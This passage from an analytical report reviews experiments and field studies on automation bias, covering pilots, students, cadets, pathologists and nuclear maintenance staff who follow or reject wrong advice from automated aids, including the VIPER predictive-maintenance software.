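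People also change their minds on a second look without any advice, and a control group that looks twice but never sees the tool's answer can show how often. If that group abandoned two of 20 correct judgements, the tool would account for about seven of the nine losses. Asking for a first judgement may also affect the result, because some people will defend an answer they have written down. Twenty cases are also too few for a precise estimate. If people keep 11 of 20 correct judgements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%.

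In many experiments, researchers show participants the advice from the start, without first asking for their own judgement. They then provide evidence that contradicts the advice and count how many people follow it anyway. This measures whether people check the advice and notice the conflict. It can't show whether a particular person would have been right without the advice, although researchers can use a control group without the tool to estimate how many people would have been.

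### False fire warnings and missed gauges

The 1992 engine-fire study was the first of a series. In a later one, reported in *Automation Bias* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots accustomed to computerised instruments flew airline-type cockpit scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots in this study and a subsequent one "remembered" several indications confirming an engine fire that had not been present, and used them to justify shutting the engine down.

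Shutting the engine down may have been defensible even if the warning was probably false, because an unneeded shutdown usually does much less harm than an engine fire. The cost rule for gearboxes would support the same choice. But these pilots seem to have believed that the other evidence supported the shutdown, not that they were taking a gamble.

Such false memories are a problem for anyone who later investigates a maintenance decision. A maintainer may sincerely but wrongly report that the vibration trace agreed with the alert, so a reading written down at the time is much better evidence.

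Mosier also reports that pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't prove that making people accountable would improve their checking.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simpler experiment that measured how an imperfect automated aid helps and hurts performance. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding.

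The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The 6.0 in the third row follows from the other figures, since students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow.

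| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **88 events that the aid handled correctly** | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| **6 events that the aid missed** | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| **6 wrong instructions** | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All 100 events** | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. They still did better overall with the aid, because it led them to get 11 more events right and six more wrong. If people responded the same way to a less reliable aid, it would stop being useful once it mishandled about one event in five. This comparison counts every event equally, but a single missed event could outweigh all the gains if the gauge that nobody looked at was the important one.

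On average, these students thought the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the real figure was 94%, so it is hard to attribute their errors to an inflated view of its accuracy. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. They may have left the monitoring to the aid even though they knew it made mistakes.

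Aircraft and nuclear plants often guard against this kind of error with a second person. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second crew member shared responsibility for watching the display but also had to solve arithmetic problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor telling participants that they must verify made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from an average of 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce omissions.

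Given the result for pairs, a second person who looks at the same screen while busy with other work may add much less protection than a reader of the maintenance record would expect from a second signature. The result doesn't show that second signatures are useless, because an inspector who comes to the gearbox later, with nothing else to do, is in a different position from a co-pilot doing arithmetic.

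### Stating the conflict openly

People who follow a computer's wrong advice may have missed the contrary evidence, or noticed it and trusted the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that stated the conflict outright. In one, modelled on the 1992 study, the computer indicates a fire in one engine while the gauges indicate that the other is failing. Seventy students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of this scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and gauges from 50% to 90%.

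On average across all versions, the students favoured neither source. They generally followed whichever was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, their choices did not differ significantly from an even split. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant also showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at the other evidence, not because they look at it and discount it.

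That conclusion is plausible, but the scenarios made the decision unusually easy. The students didn't have to find the conflicting reading, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was. Maintainers rarely have a reliability figure for either the alert or an inspection. The students also differed in ways the average didn't show. In the engine scenario, many leaned moderately towards the computer and many others towards the gauges. A plant whose workforce shows no bias on average may therefore still have some operators who defer too much and others too little.

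Students in the nuclear scenario showed a different tendency, favoring a shutdown whether the computer or the gauges pointed to one. Sixty-one students played a shift supervisor who had to decide whether to shut down a reactor that might be overheating. For half of them, the computer recommended a shutdown while the gauges looked normal, and for the other half, the computer advised against a shutdown while the gauges looked abnormal. Both groups chose to shut the reactor down about 68% of the time.

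Skitka calls this a bias towards action. The bias may be partly sensible, because students chose the shutdown more readily when they read that an overheated reactor could release radioactivity. An unnecessary shutdown cuts off electricity for some hours, while failing to shut down an overheating reactor could harm many people, so weighing these harms could justify a shutdown even if overheating was unlikely.

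A high rate of compliance with "replace" alerts in maintenance doesn't by itself show deference to software, because the same people might replace the part just as readily if a colleague suggested it. An experimenter can test for deference by giving some participants a tool that recommends replacing the part and others a tool that recommends leaving it alone, with the other evidence contradicting the tool in both groups.

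### Diagnosing faults in a simulated spacecraft

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave engineering students a task closer to technical diagnosis than Skitka's flight task, whose gauges took no expertise to read. The students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When an alarm sounded, they had to identify the fault, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, and order the right repair. If they ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red and they had to keep the system stable by hand.

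The software hid the readings needed for a diagnosis until the student clicked on them, then showed each one for 10 seconds. This let it record which readings a student had opened before ordering a repair. Students also had to log carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random, so they were diagnosing faults while doing other work.

Of the 56 students in the first experiment, 14 worked without help. The other 42 each had one of three aids. The simplest gave a diagnosis, the next added a list of actions, and the most automated also carried out the actions if the student approved them. All the students had passed a test on the faults, and those with an aid had received an explicit warning to check its diagnoses. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and wrong about the next.

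Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid, or 43%, followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. If the aided students would have done as well alone, 39 of them would have been right instead of 24, so the wrong advice led to about 15 fewer correct diagnoses, though nobody can tell which students would have been right without it.

Students with an aid diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without one. Including the 19th fault, which the aid misdiagnosed, that works out to about 18.6 correct out of 19 with an aid and 17.3 without. As in Skitka's experiment, the aid improved the total but caused mistakes that people would seldom have made alone.

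The three aids led to similar numbers of commission errors, with six, seven and five students following the wrong diagnosis. This doesn't support the idea that recommending a specific action produces more bias than giving only a diagnosis, but it isn't strong evidence against that idea either, since the counts differ by at most two students. The most automated aid did lead students to skip more checks on the hardest faults. They usually opened the necessary readings but left out the extra step of operating part of the system to see how it responded.

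Surprisingly, only seven of the 18 students who made the error had skipped any of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who noticed the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

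| What the student had done | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Skipped some of the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened all of them but could not correctly recall what they showed | 4 |
| Opened all of them, recalled the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much too low. Like the pilots with the false fire warning, they remembered evidence that fitted the advice. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

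In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey left open whether people discount a contrary reading or fail to take it in. These students mostly failed to take it in. Only one of the 11 clearly showed strong bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it. Four consulted the evidence but did not notice that it contradicted the aid, so they fit neither the weak nor the strong kind.

A log showing that a maintainer opened the vibration trend before accepting an alert is therefore weak evidence that the maintainer checked the alert. Asking for a detail that the maintainer can get only by reading the trend, such as its highest value in the past week, would be a better test. It would take a little more time, and people might still copy the number without thinking.

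The second experiment also shows how much the error rate can vary. All 88 students used the most automated aid. Of the 44 who had not seen it fail before, nine (about 20%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with five of the 14 who used that aid in the first experiment. Of the 44 who had seen it fail, only two followed the wrong diagnosis, which is relevant to training. Earlier studies of the same kind of task, which Manzey and colleagues cite, found rates from 21% to 75%. This research therefore doesn't give managers a standard rate of automation bias that they can apply to a workshop.

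Seeing the aid fail affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Trust fell sharply after an early wrong diagnosis and recovered slowly as the aid diagnosed the next faults correctly. After 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the early failure still opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among those who had not. How much maintainers say they trust a tool may therefore be a poor measure of how carefully they check it.

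### Explaining advice about hydraulic parts

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. A maintenance decision aid gave its answer from the start of each case and was right in 40 of 48 cases.

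The researchers tested whether explanations helped people decide when to follow the aid. Each student worked with four displays: one with no explanation, one showing how much weight the aid gave each sensor measurement, one showing the rules behind its answer, and one showing both the weights and the rules. The aid used the wrong measurements in four of its eight errors and weighted the measurements wrongly in the other four, so an attentive student could in principle have found the mistake in the explanation.

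None of the explanations significantly improved the students' answers, their acceptance of correct advice or their rejection of wrong advice. Trust, confidence, workload and response time did not change significantly either. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues conclude that disclosing a tool's reasoning does not necessarily improve performance.

That conclusion is fair, but the experiment can't show that explanations are useless. Each student saw only two wrong answers per display, so the whole group had only 48 chances per display to reject one. If students reject half of the wrong answers when they have no explanation, the study's estimate for the display of weights corresponds to a rejection rate of about 59%, with a plausible range from about 37% to 77%. That range includes both a very valuable improvement and a dangerous decline.

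Displaying the weights also improved the students' overall accuracy, and the improvement was close to statistically significant. It could be due to chance, particularly as the researchers compared several displays on several measures. A larger experiment with more wrong advice could settle the matter, but the extra errors would also make participants more suspicious of the tool.

The researchers taught the students a fictional company's procedure, which required them to read five sensor values, compare them with thresholds, average the resulting probabilities and choose the most likely state. An answer was correct if it matched the result of this calculation, so a student who followed the procedure carefully could always check the aid. In ordinary maintenance, a maintainer who receives an alert but finds nothing wrong on inspection has no formula for deciding which is right.

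The experiment therefore shows more about whether people can check a tool against a known procedure than whether they abandon their own diagnosis. Some jobs do involve this kind of checking. A nuclear screener may have to decide whether software has applied the plant's severity rules correctly, which is closer to the students' task than deciding whether a gearbox will last until the next inspection.

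### From students to working maintainers

These experiments differ in what a participant had to do to avoid following wrong advice.

| Experiment | Participants | How often the tool was wrong | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| False engine fire, Mosier and colleagues | Pilots | A false fire warning | Checking a warning against other signs |
| Flight task, Skitka | Students | 12 of 100 events, half of them misses | Watching gauges that are always right |
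| Written scenarios, Skitka | Students | Stated rates, from 10% to 50% | Choosing between two sources in open conflict |
| Life-support task, Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Engineering students | 1 of 19 diagnoses | Checking a diagnosis and noticing a conflict |
| Life-support task, Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Engineering students | Once after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, and once earlier for half the students | The same, plus recall of the evidence |
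| Hydraulic parts, Rajabiyazdi and colleagues | Chemical engineering students | 8 of 48 answers | Checking advice against a set procedure |

None of these experiments measured whether people abandon their own earlier judgement, which matters a great deal for a maintainer who inspects the gearbox before seeing the alert. In the life-support task, most errors came from people who had skipped a reading or not taken it in. A maintainer who has already written "oil clean, no metal particles" has taken in the evidence, so the 43% and 20% error rates are poor estimates of how often that person would follow a false alert. The rates are more relevant to a maintainer who sees the alert first and then glances at the vibration trend.

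The laboratory evidence against the automation's advice was also decisive. The gauges in Skitka's experiment were always accurate, and the life-support readings clearly ruled out the wrong diagnosis, so anyone who noticed the conflict knew what to do. A clean gearbox inspection, by contrast, only makes failure less likely, and people who notice all the evidence may still weigh it wrongly. Laboratory tasks with a certain answer can't measure this error.

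Most of the participants were students, which could distort the results in either direction. Students may follow more wrong advice than professionals would, because a maintainer with 20 years' experience may see at once that an alert makes no sense. But Mosier suggests that experience can also lead pilots to see what they expect instead of what is there, and Jovchevski and colleagues note that experienced pilots in the 1998 study made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Experienced people might also reject more good advice, but hardly any of these experiments closely examined this.

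The frequency of staged errors also distorts the results. Skitka's students encountered 12 in little more than an hour. A maintainer might work for months before a tool missed a serious fault, and would have more time to fall out of the habit of checking. Since one early failure made the life-support students check more, frequent failures in an experiment probably make people more careful than they would be with a very reliable tool. Experiments may therefore understate the danger of missed faults.

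The students also had little to lose, since they took part for course credit or modest pay and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Some probably checked less carefully than they would have if a crew's lives depended on it. On the other hand, nobody would blame them for rejecting the computer's advice, whereas a maintainer who wrongly overrides an alert may face an investigation. The maintainer may also have to decide quickly because an aircraft is waiting. Mosier describes a study in which pilots checked more information when their instruments conflicted, but searched much less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses under time pressure.

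Checking also took less effort in the laboratory than it does in the field. A student could open a reading with one click, while a maintainer may need several hours to reach a part. Even with one-click checks, students in the first life-support experiment completed 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex. The drop would probably be larger if the last check required removing a panel.

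The experiments may differ most from real maintenance work when a tool's alerts are usually wrong but still worth following, as with the gearbox tool when a failure is very expensive. The diagnosis aids in these experiments were right at least five times out of six over most of the sessions, and the researchers scored answers as right or wrong without weighing the consequences of each mistake. Under that scoring, a maintainer who sensibly followed the gearbox tool after inspections found no fault would be marked wrong nearly every time and would look like an extreme case of automation bias.

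## How trained professionals respond when advice contradicts them

Experiments on students don't show whether expertise protects people from wrong advice or mainly makes them reject more advice of every kind. Expertise in the equipment may also be of limited help, because someone who understands gearboxes may not understand how software fails.

Two recent experiments recorded trained people's judgements before showing them an AI's advice. In one, military cadets identified aircraft, and in the other, pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. Neither experiment involved maintenance. Researchers in the nuclear industry have studied people who maintain equipment, but mostly by asking for their opinions of a tool.

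### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features obscured.

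After each first answer, most participants received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers analysed errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers in practice** | 77% | 52% |
| **Changed to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice** | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
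| **Changed to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **95% confidence interval for the row above** | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The last two rows adjust for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI, and background in AI. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

The practice scores make the comparison harder to interpret. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time, so the average member of the public had barely learned the task and had little judgement of their own to rely on. Some participants also gave a wrong first answer that matched the wrong advice, so they had no correct answer to change. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's. Adjusting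 for practice scores doesn't fully solve the problem, because five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. The figure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer and the participant kept it, so it probably doesn't mean that cadets ignored a useful tool nearly half the time. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice should have appeared in four-ninths of them, or about 524. The researchers counted 516, so they can't have left out the rounds where the participant and the AI agreed.

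The counts give a rough estimate of how often people accepted correct advice that contradicted them. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice. If the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those, they changed it in about 29, compared with 20 changes to wrong advice. For the public, the same calculation gives about 78 changes to correct advice and 143 to wrong advice. The split between right and wrong advice may not have been exactly even, so the cadets' small gain from changing answers could be due to chance, but the public's loss is too large to explain that way.

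The participants didn't know that the advice was right only half the time. In a choice between two answers, such advice contains no information, so a cadet who could identify most of the aircraft would have done best to ignore it. The experiment therefore favored participants who kept their own answers, and it can't show whether cadets would use a good tool well. A squadron whose tool is usually right when it contradicts people would want them to change their minds much more often.

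Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the source had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The public's rates were nearly the same in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Asking how thoroughly a tool has been tested is a good habit, but in this experiment the source described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other.

These cadets averaged about 23 years old and had not yet served as officers. They had practised on five aircraft, so they were hardly experts at the task either. Identifying an aircraft from three visible features is also much simpler than judging the condition of a gearbox, and the answer is on the screen. The experiment is better evidence about the effects of education and selection than about those of experience.

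### Knowing about AI is a different kind of expertise

The public sample came from an earlier survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Russia and China. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers. They also scored each person's AI background based on quiz answers, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience such as programming.

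People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm, people with a little were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the same is true of maintainers, a one-hour introduction to machine learning could make them more likely to follow a false alert. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that learning about AI changed anyone's reliance on the algorithm.

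There is little evidence about people who understand AI well. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The quiz counted for a fifth of the background score, so someone could score highly by having used AI applications and read about AI in the news. Among the 236 cadets, 33 answered both correctly.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, may explain why cadets made fewer errors, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the part about AI, because AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once they accounted for which group a person belonged to. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and many people started using AI tools in between. The cadets volunteered through a course that gave them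 a few bonus points. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public, although the researchers adjusted for that.

People who have learned to do the task carefully may be harder to mislead, whatever they know about algorithms. The result therefore doesn't show plant managers that a course on AI would halve automation bias.

### Pathologists who abandoned correct estimates

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts on a task much closer to their real work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's prediction in view. In each session, they had limited time for half the images.

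This produced 560 pairs of estimates. The 38 cases mentioned earlier, in which a pathologist dropped a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one, are about 7% of the total, an average of between one and two per pathologist. Because the 560 include cases where the AI was right, the rate when it was wrong must be higher. Rosbach and colleagues note that studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

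Some of the 38 might have happened without the AI, since no control group judged the images twice unaided. A maintainer who recorded a clean inspection ten minutes earlier may be more reluctant to abandon that finding than these experts were after two weeks.

The pathologists' overall performance still improved with the AI, even though their outright switches to its estimate did harm more often than good. The improvement probably came from cases where they moved part of the way. Researchers measure such movement by the weight of advice,

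w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 49% has given the advice a weight of 0.45.

On average, the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the pathologist's own first estimate did. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that a number someone has seen pulls their judgement towards it. Giving the two estimates similar weight may also be statistically sound. If two independent estimates are each typically off by 10 points, their average will typically be off by about 7. Rosbach and colleagues also note that it would generally be rational to give independent, well-intentioned advice a weight of 0.5, but that people usually give advice only about 0.3.

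A maintainer could average their own estimate of a pump's remaining life with the tool's, but averaging wouldn't work for deciding whether to replace the pump, which is a yes-or-no choice. It would also be a mistake if the maintainer knew that the tool's estimate came from a faulty sensor.

Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI and made their errors larger, but it didn't make them abandon correct estimates more often. Relying more on the AI was partly reasonable, because their unaided estimates also got worse when they were hurried. When people estimate a percentage, relying more on wrong advice can make their errors larger. If they were deciding whether to replace a gearbox, the same reliance might instead lead more of them to abandon a correct decision.

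Pathologists relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. However, those who were more confident during the second round relied on it more, perhaps because the advice made them surer of an answer they had partly taken from it. A maintainer's confidence after seeing an alert is therefore poor evidence that they have checked it.

### Nuclear operators and the VIPER software

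Nuclear control rooms are among the few workplaces where researchers can watch licensed professionals handle realistic faults in a simulator, as Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Earlier laboratory research suggested that as a system takes over more work, people perform better while it functions and worse when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find that trade-off among licensed operators. Christopher Wickens and colleagues, including Manzey and Onnasch from the life-support experiments, replied that the work was not a proper test of the trade-off.

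If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, plants should be wary of applying results from students to control rooms. But they asked how much work automation should do. An operator who copes well when an automated system stops working might still accept a wrong diagnosis from one that seems to be working normally.

Idaho National Laboratory has studied advice from VIPER (Visualization for Predictive Maintenance Recommendation), software it developed with PSEG, the company that runs the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants in New Jersey. VIPER diagnoses faults in the pumps and other equipment that circulate cooling water at nuclear plants. One common fault is waterbox fouling, in which debris obstructs the flow of water. With each diagnosis, VIPER shows a confidence figure, the sensor readings, how unusual they are and which of them most influenced the diagnosis.

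In an early evaluation, participants used the model as one of several sources of evidence and were more willing to trust it after checking other information. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, connect this to a nuclear safety culture of "trust, but verify". They then showed a simplified version of the VIPER software at a nuclear conference and surveyed 32 people. Seven said they would trust the software over their own conclusion if the two disagreed, nine said they wouldn't and 16 were neutral.

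Those answers are about imagined behaviour, and the respondents probably didn't include the plant staff VIPER is meant for. Neutral may also have been the most sensible answer, since the question didn't mention how often the software was right. By contrast, 27 of the 32 agreed that the software displayed enough information for them to trust its recommendation. People can be satisfied with that information and still not know what they would do if the software contradicted them.

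One respondent planned to investigate the first disagreement closely and, if the software turned out to be right, accept its output more readily afterwards. But one success is weak evidence that a tool is reliable, because a tool that is right in 90% of disagreements is only 1.5 times as likely to be right in the first one as a tool that is right in 60%.

VIPER's confidence figures need checking too. In a separate test, Walker and colleagues used several models to predict a motor's temperature from unusual data. One model gave ranges that should have contained the true temperature 95% of the time. They contained it 43% of the time for the data most like its training data, and 4% for the data least like it. The researchers therefore added a warning to VIPER for unfamiliar data. An experienced operator who has never seen a pump behave a certain way has good reason to wonder whether the model's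 training data included that behavior.

The next studies involved people who work at the plants. For *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) demonstrated VIPER for two to five minutes at a booth at a PSEG staff event. They asked visitors up to four questions, and each question drew between 14 and 24 responses. The visitors, who included at least three control room operators, mostly liked VIPER. Several wanted to see normal limits beside the readings or an estimate of the time to failure. Three comments suggested a fear that AI would replace staff.

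Seven people with some exposure to maintenance then explored VIPER in more detail in 30- to 60-minute sessions, telling a researcher where to click and describing what they saw. They rated the software fairly easy to use, and six of the seven correctly identified its diagnosis when asked. The seventh did not, and a person who misreads a recommendation can act against it without meaning to.

Most of the seven said they used the table of influential readings to verify the diagnosis. The table can reveal a bad reason for a diagnosis, such as heavy reliance on a reading unrelated to fouling. It can't show whether the readings are correct, so checking the sensor or looking at the waterbox would be a better test.

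These studies measured stated trust, ease of use, mental effort and opinions about the display. None measured whether plant staff abandon a correct diagnosis when VIPER gives a wrong one. A plant can use the results to fix a confusing screen, but not to estimate how many false alerts its staff will follow.

In 2023, Walker and colleagues proposed an experiment in which each participant would face 12 scenarios, some with VIPER's recommendation and some without, and choose whether to perform or delay maintenance. They planned to record accuracy and speed, but their main measure was participants' confidence, because they reasoned that higher confidence would mean better decisions. The pathology results suggest otherwise, and a wrong recommendation could easily make someone more confident in a wrong decision. To detect automation bias, the experiment would need to include wrong recommendations.

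Several visitors to the booth suggested a better starting point, a judge-first procedure, in which operators make their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's. Walker and colleagues had considered a similar experiment, on the theory that trust will grow as the two diagnoses match more often. Matches are some evidence that both are right, but they don't show which to believe when the two disagree. Suppose an operator and a tool are each right 90% of the time about whether a waterbox is fouled, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 82% of cases, and when they disagree, each will be right half the time, so an operator who has learned from the matches to defer to the tool will do no better in those cases than by tossing a coin.

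### When the tool explains itself in words

VIPER now has a help page that uses language models to answer questions about its diagnoses and describe its charts. This could help plant staff who know pumps but not machine learning, though it also gives them more statements to check.

In demonstrations that Walker and colleagues present as largely successful, the model described a screen on which "DT" stood for differential temperature, a key sign of fouling. It called DT a "Decision Tree" in one answer and a "Digital Thermometer" in another. Anyone who works with these pumps would notice those errors, but they might not notice an equally wrong statement about how the software had calculated its confidence. Expertise is most likely to protect people from errors in their own subject, and the help page is meant to explain how the software works, which they don't know.

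The page also colours its answers according to how well an automatic checker rates their support in the source documents. In the laboratory's tests, the best checking method agreed with human reviewers about 70% of the time. A worker who reads closely only where the colour indicates weak support would therefore miss some false statements.

The laboratory has separately evaluated a predictive maintenance chatbot. ANS's *Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology (NPIC&HMIT 2025)* (2025), a conference programme, lists the work by Jeremy Mohon and colleagues as a heuristic evaluation. In a heuristic evaluation, reviewers check an interface against design principles, such as using familiar terms and helping people recover from mistakes. This takes little effort and can find problems before plant staff have to take part, but it doesn't measure how often a technician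 believes a wrong answer.

Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Trustworthiness and Trust* that they were testing how colour-coding affects people's trust, eye movements and use of a language model's answers, and comparing university students with laboratory employees. The comparison should provide some evidence about the effect of expertise, although laboratory employees aren't necessarily plant operators.

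### Deferring less or judging better

The case that experts defer less is reasonably strong. Experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to revise a diagnosis when software disagreed. An obvious explanation is that someone who has seen hundreds of worn bearings has more evidence to weigh against an alert and more reason to trust their own judgment.

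Yamani and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which people with more expertise in their task, and a better understanding of AI, tended to trust AI more. This doesn't fit neatly with the finding that experts overrule AI advice, but they could both be true, because an expert may trust a tool in general and still overrule it when it looks wrong. Only five of the 41 papers in Yamani and colleagues' review dealt with operator skill.

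But deferring less isn't the same as judging better. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes a way to separate the two for language models in nuclear work. Signal detection theory distinguishes how well people tell good advice from bad from how willing they are to follow advice at all. Suppose two maintainers respond as follows when a tool contradicts them:

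| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer** | 80% | 40% |
| **Veteran** | 60% | 20% |

The veteran makes half as many commission errors. The standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of correct advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed),

where z converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. It comes to about 1.1 for both maintainers. They are equally good at telling good advice from bad, and the veteran is simply more reluctant to follow any of it.

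Whether the newcomer or the veteran does better depends on how often the tool is right. If it is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, the newcomer makes 76 correct decisions and the veteran 64. If it is right in only 20, the newcomer makes 64 and the veteran 76. A supervisor who looks only at wrong advice would prefer the veteran in both cases. The finding that experienced pathologists rely less on AI is ambiguous in the same way. The cadets may have been better at telling correct advice from wrong, since they seem to have switched to correct advice at least as often as to wrong advice, but the estimate is too rough to be sure.

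The counterargument is that time pressure or routine removes any advantage experts have. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. It increased the pathologists' reliance on advice, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one other experiment in which it increased reliance and one in which it reduced it. The effect may depend on whether checking the advice takes longer than following it. A maintainer with an aircraft due to leave may find it quicker to override an alert, so haste could cause under-reliance instead.

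Routine use is probably the greater danger, and these experiments barely test it. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, and the pathologists judged 20 images with the AI. Walker and colleagues cite research showing that people's attention declines after about ten minutes of passive monitoring, and that experts lose skills when a system leaves them nothing active to do. After two years of seeing VIPER give the right diagnosis, an operator may no longer catch mistakes they would have caught in the first month.

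High perceived stakes could make people check automated advice more carefully. Yamani and colleagues cite a study in which people who faced higher risk spent longer verifying automated answers and were more accurate. Other studies found that risk made people trust automation less or rely on it more. Nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear work affect trust in language models.

A plant that wanted to test its own staff would need far more people than VIPER's researchers have had so far. If veterans abandoned a correct diagnosis after 7% of wrong recommendations and newcomers after 14%, an experiment would need about 300 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person saw three wrong recommendations in 12 scenarios, the experiment would need at least 100 veterans and 100 newcomers. One plant probably couldn't spare that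 many, so several would have to run the same scenarios and pool their results.

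## What accident reports and fleet records show

Maintainers, pilots and engineers often disagree with their tools in their ordinary work, but most of these disagreements leave no public record. Those that do tend to be ones that ended badly or that auditors happened to ask about. In the six cases below, official reports give at least a partial account of what the tool or calculation indicated, what people believed and which prevailed.

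### Two trials on one destroyer

The US Navy tested predictive maintenance on a class of destroyers with more reliable historical data than its other ships. It chose the USS Mason because a planned overhaul allowed it to install sensors. GAO reports that the crew did not act on the prompts in the first trial, partly because the algorithms were incorrect, but acted on them more often in the second, after corrections and coaching.

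The Navy coached crews and made the prompts more accurate at the same time, so nobody can tell which change led crews to act on more prompts. Suppose each trial produced 100 prompts, of which 40 were correct in the first trial and 80 in the second. A crew that could perfectly tell good prompts from bad would have gone from acting on 40 to acting on 80 without any coaching. If coaching had instead persuaded the crew to obey every prompt, it would have acted on all 100 in the second trial, including 20 wrong ones. Both cases would show "a higher rate of action", and GAO gives no counts that would distinguish them.

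Officials said the rate rose as the crew "began to understand the validity of the concept". But a sailor who accepts that predictive maintenance works in general can still have a good reason to reject a prompt about a particular pump.

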